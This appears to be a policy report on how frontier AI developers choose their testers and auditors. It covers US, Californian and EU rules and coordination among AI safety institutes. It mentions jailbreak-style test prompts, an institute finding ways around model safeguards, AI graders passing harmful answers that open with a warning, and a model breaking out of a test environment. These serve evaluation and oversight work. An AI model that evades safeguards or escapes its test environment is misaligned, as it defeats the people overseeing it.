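The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further than Illinois. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough.

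The developer would choose both. For the annual audit, the developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A strict auditor would still be paid for the current audit but could lose future business, as a strict New York garage could even with a fixed test fee.

The rules on reporting are much stronger. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide an unfavourable report from the government the way a bond issuer can hide a bad rating from investors. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access or scope, which would help readers tell a lenient verifier from a strict one with poor access.

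The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could ask for a review if they thought the developer had redacted too much. The developer would also have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on that response, and the government would also receive the opinion.

The bill's sections on audits and verification have no rule about replacing a verifier, though the Commerce Department could add one when it writes the licensing regulations. Suppose a verifier finds a serious weakness five months after its last report, and the developer dismisses it before the next one is due. If the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. If it invalidated an earlier favourable report, the verifier would have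 to say so within seven days. But a weakness that did neither might go unreported. The developer's filings would name its current verifier, so officials could notice the change without learning the reason.

The bill would deter developers from shopping among verifiers mainly by putting verifiers' licences at risk. Applicants for a licence would propose their own tests and methods, so verifiers could differ in strictness even if the Commerce Department found them all adequate. But the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models that verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

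The threat of losing its licence will outweigh a verifier's wish to keep a customer only if the government is likely enough to discover leniency. Suppose a contract is worth $5 million and a licence is worth $50 million over its lifetime. A verifier that cared only about money would write a lenient report to keep the contract if the chance of losing its licence were below 10%. The threat of lawsuits would add little deterrence, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct.

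Officials could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, which would raise the chance of discovering faulty ones. The wording seems to let them demand an assessment from any licensed verifier, including one the developer did not hire. Engineering colleges made similar checks in Gujarat, but researchers had also assigned the original auditors at random.

Supporters of the bill see competition among verifiers as a strength. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that such a market would attract engineers and auditors to work outside the AI companies, and would give insurers a basis for covering AI risks. Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes this model and has praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods.

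Insurance could strengthen the argument, because insurers that would have to pay for a disaster have good reason to reject reports from a lenient verifier. Developers that wanted insurance would then need a stricter one. But Freedman and Hadfield do not discuss what happens when the developer chooses among the competing verifiers, and no such insurance market exists yet to constrain that choice. The bill at least takes account of the risk by calling for annual Government Accountability Office reports on verifiers' capacity and independence.

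### Where the federal bills stand

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

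On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill that would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, but the revision would preserve stronger state laws. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois has already planned for a federal law, with a process through which a federal audit that is at least as strict could satisfy the state's requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

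Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what kind of AI law they would pursue.

Two rival proposals would give the government a larger part in testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter by the commentator Amuse on X that cites the Washington Examiner. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release. If the government ran these tests itself, developers could not choose a lenient private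 tester, but the quality of testing would depend on how strict and well staffed that one government tester was.

### Two Californian bills

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certificate would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers could decide whether to seek one, and from which organisation.

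This design would reward shopping more directly than the others compared here. A certificate from the most lenient approved organisation would give a developer the same legal protection as one from the strictest, so developers would have little reason to take a harder test. The attorney general could limit the harm by setting high standards for approval and withdrawing approval from organisations that certified too freely.

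A second bill, AB 1405, would regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. In its 2025 version, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing certain AI audits, and the public could report misconduct to the agency. A developer could still choose any enrolled auditor and switch to another later. But a register with a complaints process could help officials identify careless auditors, whose approval would then count for less.

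### European rules

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the strongest power over the choice of tester. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer does not choose them. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the penalty in Illinois.

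The Commission can use this power only to check whether a developer has followed the law when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU widely, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. The findings go to the Commission, and Article 92 does not require it to publish them. A developer can still shop for the tests it cites at release, but an examiner it did not choose might contradict them.

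The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the more routine tests. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for but could not find a qualified evaluator.

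Under the Code, the developer selects the evaluator but must explain its choice to the European AI Office and pass on any available reports. Few other arrangements require an explanation. A developer that chose an eight-day test over a month-long one would have to justify the choice by the evaluator's qualifications. But the Code does not require it to list every evaluator it approached, so one that declined because of poor access might never be mentioned. A developer could also offer terms that good evaluators would refuse, then claim that none was available.

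The AI Act has stricter rules on repeated attempts for some high-risk AI systems that need a certificate from a notified body, such as certain biometric identification systems. Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. The company must also declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. Unlike the medical device rules, Article 45 does not require notified bodies to report applications withdrawn before a decision, so a company that expects a refusal can avoid a report by withdrawing. These rules do not cover frontier models as such, and the EU has postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

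### Who would oversee the auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to examine developers under much closer supervision than now. They write that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

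The researchers propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and using standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The researchers also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

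A standard term against shopping could borrow from American rules for companies listed on the stock market. These companies must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule for AI, a verifier dismissed after finding a weakness could at least correct a misleading explanation for its departure.

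Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. The nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would help against an auditor that is lenient with every client, but it would be less effective against a developer that repeatedly changes auditors unless the nonprofit also kept a record of the changes.

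Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which would help readers tell a strict test from a lenient one. Shopping depends on readers being unable to do so. At the first level, which is current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second soon for the most advanced developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Publishing the level would give sceptical readers some of the information they need to push developers towards tougher auditors, as in Lerner and Tirole's theory, although two auditors working at the same level could still differ in strictness.

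Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if frontier audits became standard. That gives them an interest in more auditing, but their proposals would also place new restrictions on their employers.

If auditors need a licence, they may shop for a lenient certifier, just as developers may shop for a lenient auditor. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that organisations which train and certify AI auditors may compete by making their courses cheaper, faster and less demanding. A developer that only needed to show that its auditor had a credential could then hire an auditor whose credential was easy to get. They propose that governments set minimum standards for auditors' training and credentials.

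Faveri and colleagues offer an argument about incentives and no data on falling standards, but their argument shows a weakness in any rule that requires only a "qualified" auditor. The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this weakness for verifiers by making the Commerce Department the only licensor. They also say that policymakers could give industry flexibility by requiring an assessment without specifying its contents. This could undermine their own minimum, because a well-trained auditor can still carry out a very narrow audit.

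### The case for government testers

If the developer's choice of tester is the problem, the government could do the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aviation and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks to outsiders were severe or poorly understood, the firms' claims were hard to verify, and the information was sensitive.

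They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under government supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers.

Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient so that the company will choose them again. An auditor appointed by the government also wants to be chosen again, but it has to satisfy the government, which gives it a reason to do good work. This arrangement falls between a government laboratory and a free market, because private experts do the work but the developer cannot replace them. The Commission could use Article 92 to appoint auditors in this way.

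The comparison describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether public auditors produce safer products. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of risk, secrecy and market size. The recommendation rests partly on the assumption that a system works well when it suits its industry's conditions. Still, the claim about leniency fits the better evidence from Gujarat.

Cost is the main objection. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work. If CAISI spent its whole annual budget of $10 million on staff who cost $200,000 each, it could employ 50 people, with nothing left for computing. Governments also hire and buy slowly, while private auditors can add staff more easily when demand rises.

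Expertise is harder to buy than computing power. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they do not want society to depend entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. But private auditors would recruit from the same small pool of experts, so moving the work out of government would not by itself end the shortage. Higher pay might attract people from developers, but it would also make audits more expensive and could make auditors more reluctant to lose a large client.

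A government can avoid some of these costs by choosing a private tester and charging the developer for it. The government would then need only enough experts to choose well and check the work. None of the American laws and bills described here makes this routine, though the FRONTIER Act's power to order extra assessments comes close.

### Where the developer's choice survives

Among the arrangements for frontier models, only Article 92 clearly prevents the developer from either selecting or replacing the tester.

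| Arrangement | Who selects the tester? | Who pays? | Can the developer stop or replace it? | Must earlier or unfavourable results come out? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer agrees to CAISI | Taxpayers | Participation is voluntary | No duty announced | CAISI and developer |
| US cyber-testing framework | Unclear | Unclear | Participation is voluntary | Unclear | Unclear |
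| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | No legal barrier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Pledges are voluntary | Unclear | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No known limit on replacement | Completed audits, with redactions | Developer, then state and public |
| FRONTIER Act, annual auditor (bill) | Developer | Developer | No rule on replacement | Completed audits, with redactions | Developer, then government and public |
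| FRONTIER Act, verifier (bill) | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | No rule on replacement in the bill | Completed reports and urgent risks | Government and developer together, then public |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Developer, from approved certifiers | Probably developer | Certification is voluntary | Unclear | Unclear |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Whoever commissions the audit | Usually the same party | Yes, with another enrolled auditor | No general duty to publish | Whoever commissioned the audit |
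| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with reasons | Usually developer | Yes, but must explain its choice | Available reports, but no list of evaluators approached | European AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | No, and refusal can bring a fine | Commission has the findings but need not publish them | Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 45 (high-risk systems only) | Usually the company | Company | It can withdraw before a decision | Refusals, but not withdrawn applications | Company, with refusals reported to authorities and other notified bodies |

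## Joint testing: what coordination among the institutes does and could do

Most laws and agreements leave frontier developers free to choose their testers, so institutes that want to limit shopping have to agree among themselves on how to do it. They could do this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which CAISI founded in November 2024 with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

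In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain took the new role of coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British AI minister said the network's mission was to build trust in AI, but American officials said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that they wanted technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Neither government mentioned developers choosing among testers.

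### What the members share

In February 2026, the members published the points they had agreed on. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, check transcripts for errors, and say how uncertain each result is. The members had not settled how much an evaluator should reveal about a worrying capability, or how closely reports should follow a template, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

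More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, to run each question several times, to keep complete logs, and to record whether the developer's safeguards were on.

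The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, most questions about testing agents, studies of how much a model helps people, or how to interpret results. Governments need all of these to judge whether a model is dangerous. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The guidance also sets no minimum for access, time or publication. An institute that spent three days testing the public version of a model could follow every step, although readers could see from its records how limited the test had been.

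Members share methods and some test results. They have not publicly committed to telling one another what access a developer offered or whether it refused a test. Some may share this information privately, which could help them bargain with developers but would not help the public interpret a developer's list of testers.

### The joint exercises

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, checked whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or copyright violations, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

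Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. People marked the answers in each language, and on average judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not show which model received which score.

An AI model also marked the answers, and its marks differed from the human markers' 18.9% of the time in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the AI model passed 40 of those.

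The same nine members then tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They mainly aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a model whose weights are private and 23% for a smaller, open one. Not all failures were dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. Two AI markers disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language, and were usually more lenient.

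UK AISI, the European AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models. They began with the same set-up, then changed one setting at a time, such as the computing budget or the tools available. Most changes made little difference. But on 45 of a set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two testers that each tried such a task once could easily disagree about whether the model can do it, even if they used identical methods.

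### How far testers disagree about one model

The clearest comparison between institutes comes from a pilot in October and November 2024, just before the network's first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public questions. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores each institute recorded.

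| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the difference to how their software read the model's answers and how much room it gave the model to reason. Correcting both almost closed the gap.

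The 9.4-point gap between the American and British reading scores had a different cause. The teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting affected the scores. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the British gave it only basic ones.

A similar gap in a test of a dangerous skill could decide whether a developer gets a clean result. Suppose governments treated a score of 80 or higher on a hacking test as a reason to delay a release. A model that scored 82.7 at one institute and 73.3 at another would get a clean result only from the second. A developer that knew how each institute wrote its prompts could predict the difference and choose the second, even though neither institute had made a mistake or tried to please anyone.

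The pilot doesn't show that British tests are usually less demanding, because UK AISI chose basic instructions for the experiment. The pilot also covered harmless skills in a single model. How far institutes disagree about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models is still unknown.

The people marking the answers can also disagree. In the multilingual exercise, a French and an English marker read similar explanations of how to disable copyright protection, and only the French marker thought the details were usable. In another case, Canadian markers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. A clearer marking guide could settle the first disagreement, but the second reflects a difference between countries' laws.

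### Joint tests before release

Most of the models in these exercises were open, so their developers could not block the tests. The British and American institutes went further in late 2024 by jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and publishing their findings. UK AISI found several ways around Sonnet's safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

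A joint test makes it harder for a developer to play one institute off against the other, because the institutes can compare the terms they were offered. But the British and American institutes are not known to have produced a joint report on an unreleased model since then, though they have written a paper together on analysing test logs. In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to testing by both institutes, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Under separate agreements, however, the institutes need not test the same things or compare results.

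### A shared log of requests and refusals

A shared log would make it harder for developers to hide unfavourable results. Each institute would record when it asked for a model or a developer offered one, what access and time the developer proposed, and whether the institute finished the test. The log could omit the findings. Institutes would have to make the entries themselves, because a developer that is shopping among institutes has no reason to report doing so.

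A developer might offer an institute one week with a model, learn that the institute wants three, and go to another institute instead. The second institute may not know about those talks. With a log, it could ask the first why they failed and then insist on three weeks as well. For Mythos 5.1, a log would have shown whether CAISI examined the model and whether UK AISI had asked for access to it.

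Institutes could start a log without a new law, but any agreement that keeps their dealings with a developer confidential would need an exception. An entry could also reveal that an unreleased model exists, which would interest competitors and investors, so institutes could use code names and keep entries among themselves until release. The log would also need to include private evaluators, or a developer could secretly try METR or Apollo Research first.

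No such log is known to exist. The closest proposal came in October 2026, when about 400 scientists called for an international body that would keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The registry would record cases such as a model breaking out of a test environment, but not developers' approaches to testers.

A log, like the disclosure rules for medical devices, would do little to stop a developer from going straight to the most lenient institute. But it would show how often developers switch testers, which nobody could count with research ethics boards.

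### A common floor

A common floor is a minimum of access, time, tests and publication that every tester in a group insists on. It would make institutes more alike in strictness, so developers would gain less from choosing among them. For example, members might agree not to let a developer cite their work as a pre-release test unless they had three weeks, a helpful-only version of the model and the right to publish a summary. An institute offered less could still examine the model for its own government, so keeping to the floor would not mean losing all access to the model.

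Institutes could adopt a floor, meaning minimum terms for a test, without legislation, as the main ship classification societies did when they agreed on rules for ships moving between them. The institutes would not need to exchange secrets either, because a floor would not require them to share findings.

The hard part is deciding how long the minimum test should be. Suppose four institutes now accept tests of one, two, three and four weeks. A one-week minimum would change nothing, while a three-week minimum would require two institutes to ask for more time than they now accept and risk losing access. Those two would probably agree only if they trusted the others to refuse shorter tests too.

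Small institutes may also lack the staff to make use of three weeks. The AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with light tests and go further if they find something. This is sensible for a single institute, but developers could cite it to argue for a low minimum standard. Small institutes could meet a higher standard by testing together.

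The network has no common minimum standard. Its guidance standardises parts of how members run a test, but each member still negotiates access with the developer.

### Pooled results

If institutes pooled their results, a developer could no longer show one government a clean result while hiding an alarming one from another. Officials who saw every report would also be less likely to accept a single clean one. Each institute would still need to file its own report before seeing the others.

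Developers would have to let institutes pass on commercial information, and governments would need rules for sharing classified findings. Four members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they could exchange more with one another than with the other six. Developers may also worry about who else would see the results. Australia used outside groups, including the Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs, for the multilingual exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

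The institutes pool their results only to a limited extent. Members combined their results in the joint exercises, and the British and American institutes published joint findings in 2024. Even published results may not help customers compare developers. For instance, Raconteur reports that UK AISI found ways past the safeguards of all 22 models in one set of tests but did not name the models.

The Canadian institute has proposed that evaluators publish a test's purpose and methods but withhold weapons-related data and ways around safeguards. That is a reasonable rule for publication, but members have not announced a rule for what they should tell one another in confidence.

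### Assigning models to testers

If the network assigned each model to an institute, developers could not choose their tester. The network could draw lots, so that a developer would not know in advance which institute would test its next model.

The three testers in the earlier example detect 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous models. If developers always choose the weakest, half of the dangerous models pass. If the network instead draws one tester at random, about 27% pass on average. If it draws two and requires a model to satisfy both, about 6% pass on average, provided the testers' errors are unrelated. Like the rotation of bank examiners, a lottery would also make it possible to compare the institutes' strictness, though slowly.

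The lottery needs more legal backing than a log or a floor, because a developer that could reject its assigned institute and ask for another draw would in effect be choosing its tester. Export controls could prevent an American developer from sending its model to a foreign institute. Governments would also be unlikely to let a foreign institute run tests based on their nuclear secrets, so the lottery might have to exclude those tests.

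The network does not assign unreleased models to its members. In the joint exercises, members divided the work by language and analysis, not by model. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closest to such assignment.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test result instead of running its own test. This would spare developers repeated tests and free scarce experts to examine other models. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes' tests are not standardised, so the two companies might welcome an agreement that made one test enough.

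Mutual recognition strengthens one of the conditions for shopping, because a single favourable result would satisfy several governments, and it removes none of the others. Suppose three countries require a favourable result before a model can go on sale, and their institutes miss 10%, 20% and 50% of dangerous models. The table shows how many dangerous models would reach each market if developers used the most lenient test each country accepted.

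| Rule | Strictest country | Middle country | Most lenient country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country relies on its own test | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Mutual recognition without a floor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mutual recognition, with every institute detecting at least 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Without a shared minimum standard, developers can enter all three markets through the most lenient institute. The strictest country could keep paying for an excellent institute that developers no longer used, and its staff would lose experience with new models. The lenient country would attract developers while other countries bore much of the harm, so it would have little reason to become stricter. Medical device manufacturers could similarly choose the most lenient of Europe's notified bodies.

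A minimum standard would protect the middle country as well as its own test does, but the strictest country would still let in twice as many dangerous models as before, so it might insist on the right to run extra tests. Alternatively, each government could decide whether a foreign test is good enough, much as Illinois may accept a federal audit that is at least as strict as its own.

There is no known agreement on mutual recognition of frontier model tests. Neither Britain nor the United States legally requires testing before release, so neither has a requirement that a foreign test could satisfy. Informal recognition could still develop if ministers whose own institute had no access to a model reassured the public by saying that another country had tested it.

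### Shared methods and shared errors

Testers that coordinate may all make the same mistakes, which makes additional tests less useful. If every institute had relied on the AI marker that passed 40 unacceptable Japanese answers, they would all have missed the same 40. Adding a different marker may not solve this, since both markers in the agent exercise tended to be lenient.

Shared code carries a similar risk. UK AISI, the European AI Office and Australia ran part of their hacking tests on code that CAISI had written, as Seah and colleagues note, so a bug in it could have affected all three. The network's guidance also tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published tests and investigate large differences. This helps catch broken software, but evaluators may miss errors that make their results agree with the developer's.

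Institutes can reduce this risk by sharing their access terms and reporting rules but keeping some of their questions separate. Refusing to share any code would make some errors harder to find, because the pilot teams found the error behind Singapore's low score only by examining one another's code and logs. Institutes could get some of the benefits of both separation and sharing by testing independently first and comparing code afterwards.

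### Capture of the whole group

A common organisation gives developers one place to influence many testers. ITPro reports that Microsoft plans to share testing priorities and methods through the network, and that its work with CAISI includes developing shared datasets and procedures. Developers have useful technical knowledge, but a company that helps write a test can prepare for it better than its rivals can.

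Capturing all ten members would still be difficult, because they have separate budgets and answer to different authorities. A more likely problem is that the most lenient member could block any rise in the floor if every member had to agree to it. The network could let a majority raise the floor and let any member set stricter terms for itself. Members could also publish their disagreements, so that a joint report did not hide one institute's concerns.

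### Developers and governments that refuse

A developer could refuse to work with any of the institutes. If it would lose little by releasing its model without an outside test, a demanding minimum standard might leave the institutes with nothing to test before release. But refusing ten testers would attract more attention than dropping one, and the European AI Office could still use its legal powers if the model was on the European market.

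How well a floor worked would depend largely on whether CAISI accepted it. Without CAISI's acceptance, American developers could work with CAISI alone, and one that kept good relations with its own government might lose little by refusing the other nine institutes. CAISI took part in the 2024 pilot but not in the two later exercises.

The developer's government can also override the group, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before UK AISI received them. British officials had already seen Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Kelly.

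Institutes cannot solve this problem on their own, because CAISI has to follow its government's policy. Governments could agree on a fixed number of days for the American review, followed by a fixed period for partners to test the model before release. CAISI could also share its findings with partners that had no access, but the officials who withheld the model could also withhold the findings.

### Secret tests

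National-security testers have good reasons not to share their questions or detailed reports. Questions about making a nerve agent can be dangerous in themselves, and a detailed report could reveal what a government knows about another country's weapons. An institute could instead share only its conclusion and how much time and access it had.

But a test can be faulty without its conclusion showing it. Singapore's first mathematics score in the pilot did not look absurd, and the teams needed the code and logs to find out what had gone wrong. Institutes could run a harmless public test alongside each secret one, with the same software and settings, and share everything about the public test. This would expose many technical differences between the institutes, though it would not show whether one had chosen too narrow a set of secret questions.
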